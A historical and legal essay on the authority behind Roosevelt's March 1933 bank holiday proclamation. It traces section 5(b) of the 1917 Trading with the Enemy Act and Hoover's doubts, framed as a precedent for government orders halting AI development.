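# The legal authority for Roosevelt's 1933 bank holiday, and whether existing law could halt AI development

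## What Roosevelt ordered in March 1933 and why he needed a law

The bank holiday of March 1933 closed banks throughout the United States, and depositors could not withdraw or transfer their money. President Franklin D. Roosevelt ordered it in *Proclamation 2039* (1933), which he signed at 1 a.m. on 6 March, about thirty-six hours after taking office. The order ran to 9 March, and Roosevelt then extended it. He cited section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act as his authority. That statute, from October 1917, dealt with commerce and property in the war with Germany. His predecessor, Herbert Hoover, had declined to sign a similar order, largely because his Attorney General doubted that the 1917 statute allowed it. Congress approved Roosevelt's action afterwards, on 9 March.

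This sequence raises the questions of whether the order was lawful when Roosevelt signed it, before Congress had approved anything, and what the answer implies for an AI halt. An AI halt here means a government order to stop the training, release or use of artificial intelligence models, whether at one company or at all of them. Officials who want to stop a private industry within hours face the same choice as Hoover and Roosevelt. They can look for the power in an existing law, however old and whatever its original purpose, or wait for the legislature to pass a new one.

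### The order

Proclamation 2039 covered almost all financial business. Roosevelt defined "banking institutions" to include the Federal Reserve Banks, national banks, trust companies, savings banks, building and loan associations and credit unions. The definition also included any other company or person in the business of receiving deposits, making loans or discounting business paper (buying a firm's written promises of payment for less than their face value). The order applied in the territories and island possessions as well.

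During the holiday none of these institutions could pay out deposits, make loans, deal in foreign exchange, transfer credits abroad or "transact any other banking business whatsoever". A separate clause barred banks from paying out, exporting or earmarking gold, silver or currency, or doing anything else that might help people hoard them. To earmark gold is to set it aside in a vault as the property of a particular owner, often a foreign central bank. Hoarding meant withdrawing gold or currency from the banks and keeping it out of circulation.

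Roosevelt authorized the Secretary of the Treasury, with the President's approval, to relax the ban by letting any or all banks resume any or all of their usual functions. The Secretary could also allow certificates backed by bank assets as substitutes for cash, and could have banks open special accounts for new deposits, which customers could withdraw freely. He began using these powers at once. The Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Bulletin* (1933) for March reprints seven regulations dated 6 March, which let banks make change, open safe-deposit boxes, cash government checks and finance shipments of food, provided they paid out no gold. A regulation of 7 March went much further and permitted whatever banking was "absolutely necessary" for food, medicine, wages and similar needs. In practice, the holiday was a total prohibition from which the Treasury granted exceptions, and after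 9 March the government reopened the banks in the same way, by license.

Roosevelt quoted the penalty for disobeying from section 16 of the 1917 Act: a fine of up to $10,000, up to ten years in prison for an individual, or both.

### The run on gold

In early 1933 the United States was still on the gold standard. Anyone who held dollars, at home or abroad, could exchange them for gold at $20.67 an ounce. The Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, consisted of twelve regional Reserve Banks and a supervising Board in Washington. The Reserve Banks held much of the gold that backed the dollar, and the law required them to keep gold worth at least 40 percent of the paper notes they issued.

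A rush to withdraw money therefore reduced the Federal Reserve Banks' spare gold in two ways. Every additional $100 in notes tied up another $40 of gold, and any gold coin people withdrew left the vaults. The *Federal Reserve Bulletin* (1933) for April put the demand for currency between 15 February and 4 March at $1,630 million, of which $300 million was for gold coin and gold certificates (paper claims on gold). More than half of the total came in the first three days of March. The twelve banks' combined reserves fell from 65.6 percent of their notes and deposits on 1 February to 45.1 percent on 4 March.

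The twelve Federal Reserve Banks together still held $416 million more in reserves than the law required. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York was much weaker, because foreigners and large holders turned their dollars into gold there. In *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?*, Wigmore (1987) used the bank's daily records and found that it lost 61 percent of its gold reserves between 1 February and 4 March. That left $381 million, while foreigners had more than $600 million on deposit in New York City banks. Over the same weeks, the gold it held under earmark for other owners rose from $97 million to $391 million. The other Reserve Banks had gold to spare, but on 3 March the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago refused to help New York by taking $100 million of its government securities. The next day, the Federal Reserve Board declined to compel such lending.

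Historians disagree about what drove the crisis. In its annual report for 1933, the Board blamed a loss of confidence in the solvency of banks, whose assets had shrunk as prices fell. Wigmore instead stresses the expectation that Roosevelt would devalue the dollar, which gave every holder of dollars a reason to exchange them for gold beforehand. He points out that the big New York commercial banks still had $5.7 billion in highly liquid assets against $5.8 billion in demand deposits and Federal Reserve loans, and did not want to close. His evidence is persuasive on the timing of the New York closure. It explains less about Michigan, where the closures began, and most of the money Americans withdrew in those weeks was ordinary paper currency. The disagreement matters legally because section 5(b) dealt with foreign exchange, gold and currency but did not mention insolvent banks.

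### Chronology

The main dates, from the March *Federal Reserve Bulletin* and from Jabaily, in *Bank Holiday of 1933*, a history for the Federal Reserve, are these:

- **14 February:** The Governor of Michigan closed the state's banks for a week, and the closure continued after that.
- **25 February:** Maryland declared a bank holiday, and many other states did the same within days. Congress passed a joint resolution on the control of national banks.
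- **1 March:** George Harrison, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Washington that his bank's gold had fallen below the legal minimum.
- **4 March:** The Governor of New York proclaimed a bank holiday, as did officials in Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. All twelve Reserve Banks stayed shut. Roosevelt took office.
- **5 March:** Roosevelt called Congress into special session for 9 March.
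- **6 March:** Roosevelt signed Proclamation 2039.
- **9 March:** Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act. Roosevelt signed it at 8:30 p.m. and extended the holiday until further notice.
- **13 March:** The first licensed banks reopened, in the twelve cities that had a Reserve Bank.

By 29 March, about 12,800 of the 18,000 banks operating before the crisis had licenses to open without restriction, according to the Federal Reserve Board. Gold also came back, and by 5 April the reserve ratio had recovered to 59.7 percent.

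### Why the governors' closures were not enough

When Roosevelt took office on 4 March, the banks in almost every state were already closed or operating under restrictions. But a governor's power to close a bank depended on who had chartered it. The United States had both federal and state banking law, and a bank's charter and Federal Reserve membership determined which officials had authority over it. The numbers below combine the licensed and unlicensed banks in the April *Federal Reserve Bulletin*; the last row includes mutual savings banks and private banks.

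| Type of bank | Charter | Member of the Federal Reserve | Number | Who licensed it to reopen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National bank | Federal | Yes, by law | about 5,900 | Treasury |
| State member bank | State | Yes, by choice | about 790 | Treasury |
| State nonmember bank | State | No | about 11,300 | State authorities |

Governors acted under state law, which applied to the banks in the second and third rows. National banks answered to the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal official, and strictly speaking a governor could not legally close them. Congress dealt with that gap in its resolution of 25 February, printed in *Presidential Proclamations, Federal Legislation, Executive Orders, Regulations, and other Documents*, an official compilation of 1933. The resolution gave the Comptroller, with the approval of the Secretary of the Treasury, the same powers over national banks in any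 state that the state's officials had over its state banks. It was to last six months, and the President could extend it for six more.

The state holidays did not cover the Reserve Banks, over which governors had no authority. According to Jabaily, before New York closed its banks, Treasury Secretary Ogden Mills and the head of the Federal Reserve Board, Eugene Meyer, suggested that Harrison ask Governor Herbert Lehman for a state holiday. Harrison at first refused, partly because the New York Reserve Bank would still have to pay out gold to foreigners. The economist George Selgin, in a history of the New Deal for the Cato Institute, argues that ordinary banks did not need a national holiday by then, since the state closures had stopped the runs on them, and that its purpose was to keep the Federal Reserve from being forced off the gold standard.

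The Reserve Banks closed on 4 March, two days before any presidential order, but they could hardly stay closed for long on their own authority while the law still made the dollar convertible into gold. On 3 March, the directors of the New York Reserve Bank had resolved to suspend gold payments if they could get neither legislation nor a holiday. By Wigmore's account, the chairman of the city's clearing house, the association through which its banks settled their debts to one another, told the directors at the same meeting that to go on paying was "probably the legal thing to do". A valid federal order would give the bank a legal ground for refusing to pay.

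Such an order would also replace differing state restrictions with a single rule. It extended federal power well beyond the banks it usually covered. Nearly two thirds of the banks that Roosevelt closed had no federal charter and did not belong to the Federal Reserve, so state officials regulated them.

### Why the order needed a law

An American President has no general power to command private businesses. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal law. The President carries out those laws and has some powers of his own, such as command of the armed forces. A presidential order that binds a private bank must therefore rest on an act of Congress or on one of the President's constitutional powers. The Supreme Court stated this rule in 1952 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

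Roosevelt's first two proclamations, both in the official volume of *Proclamations* (1933), relied on different sources of authority. On 5 March he called Congress into special session. He cited no statute and needed none, because the Constitution lets a President convene Congress on "extraordinary occasions". In Proclamation 2039, which declared the bank holiday, he wrote that he acted "by virtue of the authority vested in me by said Act", meaning the Act of 1917, and named no other source of power. He was more careful in his executive order of 10 March on reopening the banks, which the Federal Reserve Board reprinted. There he cited both the newly amended statute and "all other authority vested in me". If section 5(b) of the 1917 Act did not authorize the closure, anyone defending it would have needed a legal ground that Roosevelt had not claimed.

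The threat of prison also depended on the statute, because federal courts can punish only conduct that an act of Congress has made a crime. Section 16, as Roosevelt quoted it, punished disobedience to a presidential order "issued in compliance with the provisions of this Act". A banker prosecuted for paying out deposits on 7 March could have argued that the closure order did not comply with the Act.

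Roosevelt also could not fill the gap simply by declaring an emergency. He did declare one, saying that hoarding at home and currency speculation abroad were draining the country's gold. But in American law, an emergency power is usually one that Congress has already written into a statute and that takes effect only when a stated condition is met, such as a war or a presidential declaration. The declaration activates the power but does not expand it. The Congressional Research Service, in *Presidential Emergency Powers* (1996), calls these powers standby authorities and reports that a Senate committee in the 1970s counted 470 statutes that contained them.

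The President's authority therefore depends on the condition in the particular statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 1917 Act by its terms "seemed intended for use only in time of war", and by March 1933 the United States had been at peace with Germany for more than eleven years. Roosevelt invoked a national emergency declared by the President, a condition that Congress did not add to section 5(b) until the act of 9 March.

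## The 1917 wartime statute and its 1918 amendment

The Trading with the Enemy Act became law on 6 October 1917, six months after the United States entered the war against Germany. The historian Benjamin Coates writes in *The Secret Life of Statutes* (2018) that its backers wanted to keep Germany from using American resources and to "conscript" German property in the United States for the American war effort. Section 5(b), the clause that Roosevelt cited in 1933, served the first of these aims. It entered the bill late and drew little discussion.

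### What the Act was for

Trade with an enemy was already unlawful in 1917. American courts treated such dealings as void, or suspended the parties' rights until the war ended. But nobody could go to prison for them, because Congress had not made them a crime. Charles Warren, the Assistant Attorney General who drafted most of the Act, also told senators that the old rulings were outdated. He argued that trade had once meant moving goods, but an enemy now gained even more from transfers of money and credit "by letter, cable, or wireless". The National Bank of Commerce in New York reprinted his remarks, with the Act and a Senate committee's report, in *Trading with the Enemy Act* (1917), a booklet for bankers.

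Section 3, the main prohibition, made it a crime for anyone in the United States to trade with an enemy, or with an enemy's ally, without a license from the President. "Trade" included paying a debt, lending money and carrying out a contract. Whether someone counted as an "enemy" depended mostly on residence and place of business. An American living in Berlin was an enemy, but a German living in New York was not unless the President proclaimed him one. Warren presented the licenses as the lenient part of the scheme, since the courts had forbidden all dealings with the enemy and officials could now permit the harmless ones. The Treasury also used licenses to reopen the banks in 1933.

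Congress created an official called the alien property custodian, who took over money and goods belonging to enemies and invested the money in US government bonds. Coates reports that the first custodian, A. Mitchell Palmer, held property worth $135 million by January 1918.

### How section 5(b) entered the bill

The House of Representatives passed its version of the bill in July 1917. It put the Secretary of Commerce in charge of most of the licensing and gave nobody a general power over foreign exchange. At the end of July, Treasury Secretary William G. McAdoo wrote to President Woodrow Wilson that he and the Federal Reserve Board had studied the matter thoroughly. He considered it vital that the Treasury control foreign exchange and foreign credits "during the period of the war". Milton C. Elliott, the Board's general counsel, supplied the amendment that became section 5(b). According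 to Coates, he did so while the Treasury and Commerce departments were struggling over authority for enemy financial transactions.

The two secretaries' letters suggest that the financial clause itself caused little of the trouble. Commerce Secretary William C. Redfield told Wilson in a letter that he had been "glad to approve" Treasury control of financial matters. He objected to a separate proposal about clearances, the permits that ships needed to leave port. Treasury Secretary McAdoo insisted in a letter to Redfield on 31 July that he only wanted Commerce's instructions to customs collectors to pass through the Treasury. Redfield saw the proposal as an attempt to recover powers that the Treasury had lost fourteen years earlier. In his reply of 1 August, he called McAdoo's conduct discourteous and complained that McAdoo had told senators that Redfield approved a number of other amendments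 "of whose tenor I know nothing at all".

In late July, the cabinet members most concerned with the bill were arguing about ships, and the Attorney General had not yet studied the clause on the foreign exchange power. He had told Wilson that he could offer no opinion on it without reading it and thinking about it carefully. McAdoo answered that he had not supposed Wilson wanted the Attorney General's view on a purely financial question.

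The power also grew while the bill was in Congress. The Senate Commerce Committee's report of 15 August, which the National Bank of Commerce reprinted, describes a narrower Treasury clause, then numbered 5(c). It allowed the Secretary of the Treasury to investigate foreign exchange dealings, exports of gold and silver, and transfers of foreign credits. He could delay an export of gold, silver or money for at most 90 days, and only if it might lead to a violation of the Act. The law Wilson signed seven weeks later gave the power to the President, who could "regulate, or prohibit" transactions as well as investigate them, without having to suspect a violation.

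### The text in 1917 and in 1918

Section 5(b) let the President "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" a list of dealings "by means of licenses or otherwise". Congress rewrote it on 24 September 1918, in section 5 of the *Supplement to Second Liberty Bond Act* (1918). The table compares the two versions as printed in the Statutes at Large, the official record of acts of Congress.

| Subject | 1917 (40 Stat. 411, 415) | 1918 (40 Stat. 966) |
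|---|---|---|
| Foreign exchange | Any transactions | Same |
| Gold or silver coin, bullion and currency | Export and earmarking | Export, earmarking, hoarding and melting |
| Transfers of credit | Any form, except for purely domestic transactions | Same, with the same exception |
| Transfers of debt instruments and of ownership of property | Between the United States and any foreign country, or between residents of foreign countries | Same |
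| US government bonds | No separate power | Power to investigate and regulate trading, but not to prohibit sales for cash |
| Information | Sworn statements and business records | Same |
| Time limit | None | None, except that the bond power ended two years after the war |

Both versions of section 5(b) applied to dealings "by any person within the United States", and neither required an enemy to be involved, because the foreign country could be "enemy, ally of enemy or otherwise". The criminal ban in section 3, by contrast, applied only if there was an enemy to trade with.

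The word "hoarding" was not in the 1917 Act. Congress added it in 1918, in a law that dealt mainly with tax exemptions for war bonds. According to the conference report, *Second Liberty-Bond Act Amendments* (1918), the House had proposed giving the President power over the hoarding and melting of gold and over trading in government bonds. The Senate struck out the whole provision. The conferees, the members of both chambers who settled the differences, restored the power over gold and narrowed the one over bonds. They reported on 23 September, and the bill became law the next day.

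In explaining the compromise, the House conferees mentioned only "the hoarding or melting of gold", but the enacted text also covers silver and "currency", which ordinarily includes paper money. This broader wording mattered little in 1918 but became very important by 1933, when most of what people withdrew from the banks was paper.

The new words also gave section 5(b) a clearer domestic reach, since someone who hides gold coins at home deals with no foreign country. Coates summarizes the clause as a power over financial transactions involving foreign countries, which fairly describes most of it but not the ban on hoarding. The phrase "between the United States and any foreign country" comes near the end of the list, after the transfers of debts and property. If it applied to everything before it, the ban would cover almost nothing.

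In 1917 Congress expressly excluded domestic credit from the President's power over transfers of credit. The exclusion covered credits "relating solely to transactions to be executed wholly within the United States", such as a bank transfer from a buyer in Ohio to a seller in Ohio. Congress kept the exclusion word for word when it rewrote the rest of the sentence in 1918. The exclusion appears in brackets after "transfers of credit in any form", so it limits that item and not the power over gold, silver and currency.

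Section 5(b) had no expiry date and no words confining it to wartime, apart from the limit on the bond power. Congress wrote such limits into other provisions when it wanted them. The 1917 Act let the President censor foreign mail and cables, or shut out foreign insurance companies, only "during the present war". The 1918 statute put a limit of two years after the war on its tax exemptions, on the Treasury's arrangements to stabilize foreign currencies and on the power over bond trading. The power over hoarding is in the same sentence as the bond power but has no such limit.

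From the wording alone, a lawyer could reasonably conclude that Congress had made the main power permanent, but the surrounding evidence is less favorable to that view. The formal title describes an act "to define, regulate, and punish trading with the enemy, and for other purposes", and McAdoo had asked for the foreign exchange power for the duration of the war. Congress may also have doubted that the power would last. In April 1918 it passed the Pittman Act, under which the government melted millions of silver dollars and was later to buy silver to replace them. One clause, which the coin-grading company PCGS reprints in *Silver Dollars & Trade Dollars of the United States*, provided that authority under section 5 over silver exports should "continue until" those purchases were complete. The clause was unnecessary if the authority was already permanent, though legislators sometimes add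 such words only to be safe.

The wording and context both fit the reading that Congress meant the Act to stay in force and be used in later wars. Representative Andrew Jackson Montague of Virginia said roughly this in the House in July 1917, when he warned that "other wars may grow out of this war". He was speaking of the bill in general, since the foreign exchange clause was not yet in it. Coates concludes that legislators expected presidents to invoke the Act in future wars but not in peacetime. He writes that if anyone in 1917 thought it would cover a domestic economic crisis with no war and no enemy, they did not say so publicly.

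### Why the Act outlived the war

The armistice of November 1918 stopped the fighting but did not legally end the war, so wartime statutes stayed in force. On 3 March 1921 Congress passed a joint resolution directing that many of them be read as though the war and the emergency were over. The Trading with the Enemy Act was "expressly excepted", according to a note in the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal law. In July 1921 Congress formally ended the war with Germany by another resolution, under which the United States kept the property it had seized.

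Congress had commercial reasons for keeping the Act in force. Representative Nicholas Longworth of Ohio, whom Coates quotes, called it "the sole bar" to a flood of German goods, especially dyes, and the only protection for the new American chemical industry. That industry depended heavily on confiscated German patents. In April 1919 Francis P. Garvan, Palmer's successor as custodian, had sold 4,500 of them for $250,000 to the Chemical Foundation, a new body of which he was president. Estimates of their value ran as high as $8 million. The foundation licensed the patents to American firms.

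Deciding what to do with the seized property also took years. As late as January 1928, the Senate Finance Committee held hearings, published as *Return of Alien Property* (1928), on a bill to return the property the custodian still held to its German owners.

Section 5(b) survived because Congress exempted the whole Act, for reasons unrelated to bank withdrawals or the gold standard. Longworth's argument was about dyes. The exemption is good evidence that the clause was still law in 1933, but weak evidence that Congress had considered whether a President could use it in peacetime.

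### The "sleight-of-hand" recollection

Walter Wyatt, a former law clerk of Elliott's, gave another explanation for why the clause lasted. In March 1966 he wrote to Raymond Moley, a former adviser to Roosevelt, that the broad wording had been a "sleight-of-hand". Coates reports that Wyatt described the drafting as deliberate and meant to ensure that section 5(b) survived the war.

Wyatt was in a position to know, since he worked at the Federal Reserve during the war and helped with an amendment to the Act. His story is consistent with the missing time limit and with how quickly a power to investigate and delay became a power to prohibit.

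But he was writing nearly half a century later, about a clause he had relied on in his own legal opinion. As the Board's general counsel in 1932, he wrote the memorandum arguing that section 5(b) let the President halt domestic financial transactions. McAdoo's request to Wilson for a wartime power is also evidence against a longer-term plan. Either Elliott did not tell McAdoo of any such plan, or McAdoo did not tell Wilson, or there was no such plan.

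The broad reference to foreign countries "or otherwise" also had an ordinary wartime use. John Quinn, a New York lawyer who wrote the introduction to the National Bank of Commerce booklet, warned that Germany was supporting its currency through banks in Latin America and Asia. To stop that, the government had to control dealings with neutral countries as well as enemy ones. Quinn had lobbied for the bill and was writing about its banking provisions, yet he did not mention section 5(b). He told bankers that the only previously legal activity the Act prohibited was dealing with Germany's allies. His omission shows how easily an expert could overlook the clause, but it is not evidence that Elliott hid anything in it.

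In 1976 a subcommittee of the House Committee on International Relations collected the documents on the Act in *Trading with the Enemy*. The volume runs to almost 700 pages, but it calls the legislative history of section 5(b) "short and sketchy" (quoted in Coates).

Wyatt's account is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. If true, it explains why section 5(b) had no end date, but it does little to show that Congress knowingly granted a peacetime power, since the sleight of hand would have worked only if Congress did not notice it. It also does not explain how the clause could apply to ordinary banking inside the United States. The 1917 text excluded domestic credit, and Congress added the word "hoarding" only a year later.

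## Hoover's lawyers and the proclamation he did not sign, 1932 to 4 March 1933

Walter Wyatt wrote his memorandum in 1932, when most banks were still open and the Federal Reserve's main worry was gold. Britain had left the gold standard in September 1931, and holders of dollars feared that the United States would follow. In his Cato Institute history, Selgin dates the first discussion of the Trading with the Enemy Act to January 1932, when Hoover's advisers considered using it to suspend or restrict gold payments by the Reserve Banks, though nothing came of the idea at the time.

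Wyatt's conclusion that section 5(b) let the President halt domestic transactions bound nobody outside the Federal Reserve Board. A President normally consults the Attorney General on the limits of his own powers, and the Attorney General's department would have to defend the order in court. But a written legal argument for national action already existed when Michigan's banks closed in February 1933. Roosevelt also learned of the argument after he asked an aide to look for wartime powers still in force.

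Officials at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve now urged Hoover to use the Act, and Wyatt drafted a resolution for the purpose. The danger did not yet look extreme. On 25 February the Federal Reserve Board (1933) answered a letter from Hoover, saying that currency withdrawals were large and gold withdrawals had risen "to some extent". As far as it knew, the export of capital was still "a relatively small item".

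### Glass's doubts

Hoover consulted Attorney General William D. Mitchell and Senator Carter Glass of Virginia about the law. Glass, a Democrat and a former Treasury Secretary, had steered the Federal Reserve Act through the House in 1913. According to Selgin, both men doubted that the plan would survive a legal challenge unless Congress approved it afterwards.

The fullest version of Glass's objection is in his authorized biography, which Hoover quotes in *The Memoirs*. It describes a conversation on the night of 3 March, in which Roosevelt told Glass that he intended to close all the banks, and that the 1917 Act gave him the authority because Congress had never rescinded it. Glass replied that this was "highly questionable", since the Act had probably lapsed when the peace treaty was signed, if not before. Roosevelt said that his advice was "precisely the opposite", and Glass called that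 advice "expedient".

This is reconstructed dialogue, and Hoover chose it for a memoir in which he blamed Roosevelt for the panic. It is still believable as a record of what Glass thought. The claim that the whole Act had lapsed was weak, because Congress had expressly kept it in force in 1921. Glass's broader doubt that a President could use the Act in peacetime was better founded. His opinion also mattered politically in a way that Wyatt's did not. Democrats would control both chambers of the next Congress, and if their leading expert on banking thought an order unlawful, Hoover could not assume that they would approve it.

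### Mitchell's advice on 2 March

By the evening of Thursday 2 March, Hoover had less than two days left in office. According to the minutes of the Federal Reserve Board (1933) for that night, Treasury Secretary Mills asked Mitchell shortly before dinner whether the President could declare a bank holiday under the 1917 Act, and arranged for Wyatt and a Treasury lawyer named Harlan to discuss it with him. After a long discussion, Mitchell authorized them to tell Mills that section 5 gave "sufficient color of authority" to justify the President in acting if he felt the emergency warranted it.

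Color of authority means a plausible but not clear legal basis for an official act, so Mitchell was not advising that Congress had granted the power. He thought a President who closed the banks would have a respectable argument, but had to decide for himself whether the emergency justified the legal risk. Mitchell took the plan seriously enough to go to Mills's office and work on a draft order with Wyatt, Harlan and Chester Morrill, the Board's secretary.

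Later that evening Mills gave the Board a more guarded account of Mitchell's view. Mitchell thought the President could act if he considered the emergency great enough, but the matter was "not free from doubt". He did not feel he should advise Hoover to go ahead without the incoming administration's approval.

Two other accounts make Mitchell sound more negative. Francis Gloyd Awalt, the Acting Comptroller of the Currency, joined the Board's meeting at about ten o'clock and wrote down his memories of it in 1958. In *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933*, Awalt (1969) says that Mitchell called the authority weak, "a mere shoe string", and wanted everyone's consent and provision for emergency legislation. Hoover wrote to Eugene Meyer, the head of the Board, on 4 March (White House, 1933) that Mitchell had renewed his opinion that the Board was relying on authorities "inadequate unless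 supported by the incoming Administration".

All of these accounts report Mitchell's advice second-hand. The minutes deserve the most weight because they were written at the time and the Board had no obvious reason to overstate his doubts. Hoover was defending his refusal to act, and "inadequate" is a stronger word than anything in the minutes. Still, the accounts agree that Mitchell thought the power usable but doubtful, and that he made Roosevelt's support a condition of using it.

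### Limiting withdrawals or closing the banks

While Mills was asking Mitchell about a bank holiday, Hoover was asking the Board about a smaller measure, using section 5 "for the purpose of limiting the use of coin and currency to necessary purposes". His letter reached Meyer's office during the dinner hour on 2 March. If the Board agreed, he wanted a recommendation and a draft proclamation, which he thought he should issue before the banks opened the next morning. He also asked the Board to reconsider a federal guarantee of bank deposits, whose dangers it had pointed out to him on 28 February.

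Under the narrower order, banks would have stayed open and paid out money for ordinary business but not for hoarding, and the government would have limited foreign exchange in the same way. Hoover argued in his memoirs that this would have kept nearly all the banks from closing and given the panic time to subside.

Two members of the Board, Adolph Miller and Charles Hamlin, took a similar view. According to Awalt, they thought the government could invoke the Act to prevent further withdrawals for hoarding, and that the situation would then clear up without a holiday. Hoover's memoirs support this in Miller's case, since they describe how he and Mills sought Roosevelt's support for the order at Hoover's suggestion. Mills and Meyer thought it was too late for half measures. They pointed out that many banks were already effectively closed and that the drain on the rest would probably be disastrous.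 New York's savings banks were also due to impose a sixty-day restriction on withdrawals the next morning. Awalt, too, saw no alternative to a holiday.

The minutes record no such division. They report the Board's "unanimous view" that the situation demanded a holiday on Friday, Saturday and Monday. Miller and Hamlin may have changed their minds by the end of the meeting, or joined the majority so that the Board could present a united position. Hoover's later complaint is harder to reconcile with the record. He wrote that most of the Board "again declined to have any part" in his proposed recommendations, yet on the next page he listed the same majority among those pressing him to declare a holiday. Most likely, the Board would not endorse the limited order he had asked about because it wanted him to go further.

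An order against hoarding carried less legal risk than a general closure, because section 5(b) mentioned hoarding, while a general closure also stopped loans and payments by check. But the limited order would have been difficult to apply. A bank clerk would have had to decide whether a customer asking for $500 in cash wanted to pay his workers or hide the money at home, and frightened depositors would all have claimed to need it. On 7 March, Roosevelt's Treasury adopted a similar rule when it kept banks closed but let them do business that was "absolutely necessary".

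Accounts differ on which order Hoover was willing to sign. In his memoirs, he insisted that he had refused to declare a holiday and had offered only the controls on withdrawals and exchange. Awalt remembered Mills telling the Board that Hoover was ready to declare a three-day holiday if the new administration met his terms. *The Banking Crisis*, a short account of Hoover's last weeks in office, gives an intermediate version, in which he would not take so drastic a step without Roosevelt's agreement. That version is consistent with Mitchell helping to draft an order that same evening, after Mills had asked him about a holiday.

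### The two conditions

Roosevelt held no federal office on 2 March, so his consent could not add to the authority the statute gave Hoover. The minutes do not record why Mitchell insisted on it, but the dates suggest a practical reason. Hoover's term ended at noon on Saturday 4 March, and the Board wanted a holiday that also covered the following Monday. Roosevelt could have revoked the order after a day and a half. His Attorney General would also have had to defend it in court and decide whether to prosecute a bank that ignored it.

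Mills set a second condition, that Roosevelt agree to call Congress into special session on the Monday. The outgoing Congress expired with Hoover's term, and the new one was not due to meet until January 1934 unless a President summoned it. The Board also demanded a special session, in which Congress would have to pass a bill by Tuesday, in a form agreed by Monday morning. Part of that bill already existed in draft.

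Awalt recalled Mills saying it "might be fatal" to declare a holiday without being sure Congress would meet. Selgin takes this as fear of the consequences if the holiday turned out to be illegal. Mills may well have had that in mind, but in Awalt's account he was speaking of a holiday with no legislation to follow. A closure without a plan for reopening would have been dangerous even if every lawyer had agreed it was lawful, because the banks could not simply reopen a few days later with the same assets and the same frightened customers. Congress therefore had to both approve the closure and provide the means to end it.

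### Roosevelt's answer

On the night of 2 March the two sides negotiated by telephone. Mills called William Woodin, Roosevelt's choice for Treasury Secretary, in New York, and Woodin then called Roosevelt at the Mayflower Hotel in Washington, less than a mile from the White House. Roosevelt suggested that Hoover declare a holiday until noon on Saturday, and said he would then "take the further responsibility". Mills rejected this. At two in the morning he tried to telephone Hoover but learned that the President had gone to bed, and the meeting broke up.

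Hoover and Roosevelt did not reach an agreement the next day. Roosevelt felt, in Awalt's words, that Hoover had "ample authority" under the Act to deal with the immediate situation, and he refused to make commitments or assume any authority before he took office. Hoover would not sign the proclamation unless Roosevelt said that he agreed and promised a special session. Some of Hoover's advisers thought he should take the chance and sign anyway. Hoover telephoned Roosevelt for the last time at about eleven that night, and Roosevelt told him that he did not want the proclamation issued. According to *The Banking Crisis*, Roosevelt said that the state governors were free to do as they wished.

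Hoover and Roosevelt disagreed about who should carry the legal risk. Roosevelt maintained that the President already had the power, in which case Hoover needed nobody's permission. But if Mitchell was right that the power was doubtful, Hoover would have been answerable for any order he issued alone, and Roosevelt could have disowned it. Hoover later argued, fairly, that if Roosevelt believed the power existed, he had all the more reason to join in using it at once. Political distrust made matters worse. Hoover suspected Roosevelt of letting the crisis deepen in order to blame Hoover for it, and Selgin thinks Roosevelt had little to gain politically by cooperating.

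### The help Congress could give

Hoover's administration already had some legislation to use. On 25 February, Congress had given Awalt, as Acting Comptroller, the power to treat national banks as each state treated its own. The resolution, as printed in *Presidential Proclamations, Federal Legislation, Executive Orders, Regulations, and other Documents*, let him use this power "to such extent as he deems advisable". If officials in a state could limit withdrawals to 5 percent of each account, for example, he could apply the same limit to the national banks there. The power covered state laws "now in force or hereafter enacted", so a state legislature could widen it by passing a new law. The Comptroller could not use the resolution to allow branches or mergers that existing law forbade.

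This authority was narrower than the one Hoover's advisers were looking for in section 5(b), but much more secure. Together with state officials' orders, it could be used to close or restrict a state's ordinary commercial banks without any argument about a wartime statute. The Comptroller had to follow each state's law, however, and gained no power to restrict withdrawals where state officials had none. The resolution did not cover the Federal Reserve Banks or foreign exchange.

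On 3 March officials prepared two documents for the Board to consider. One was a proclamation under section 5 that declared a holiday and regulated dealings in cash and foreign exchange. The other was a joint resolution, in case Congress could act that night. If Congress had passed it, Hoover would no longer have had to depend on Wyatt's reading of the 1917 Act or on Roosevelt's consent. But the Senate adjourned before the resolution could pass.

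Congress still had time for some banking legislation. Another joint resolution dated 3 March let the Comptroller make rules for the receipt and withdrawal of deposits at banks in the District of Columbia. Closing banks nationwide was a far larger request to make of senators on the last night of a session, and the leading Democrats were waiting for Roosevelt. Hoover had already asked Glass and Senator Joseph Robinson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, to press Roosevelt to approve the use of the old wartime powers. By Hoover's account, they replied that nothing could be done without Roosevelt's approval and that he would not approve any action.

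### The losses of 3 March

Hoover had written on 2 March that any proclamation should come before the banks opened the next morning. None came, so the Reserve Banks went through another full day of withdrawals. Awalt wrote that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lost more than $200 million in gold on 3 March, through wire transfers, exports and earmarking, and another $150 million in currency. It ended the day about $250 million short of its required reserves. At that rate of gold loss, the $381 million in gold that Wigmore says it held on 4 March would have lasted less than two more days.

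These figures somewhat overstate the damage to the country. Wire transfers could move gold from New York to another Reserve Bank without taking it out of the Federal Reserve System, and earmarked gold stayed in the vault under a new owner. But the losses in New York also alarmed Chicago's bankers, who knew that the New York Reserve Bank would have to borrow from the one in Chicago and expected the gold to go to New York and perhaps abroad. To keep it in the city, the larger banks ordered about $100 million of it for themselves. An order that morning against hoarding and earmarking might have prevented much of this, even without a general closure, if the banks had obeyed it.

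Jabaily recounts that the directors of the New York Reserve Bank asked the Board on 3 March to urge Hoover to proclaim a national holiday. The Board met again at about ten that night and sent Hoover a letter stressing the great need to act, but Mills had already told its members that there was no chance of a national proclamation. Meyer and his staff turned to the governors of the states that had Reserve Banks, with only a few hours left before the banks were due to open. Awalt recalled that the Governor of Illinois would not act before New York did, and that Governor Lehman of New York at first refused because no responsible authority in his state had asked him to. Governor Pinchot of Pennsylvania was in Washington and did not answer his telephone or door, so they sent a fire engine to wake him.

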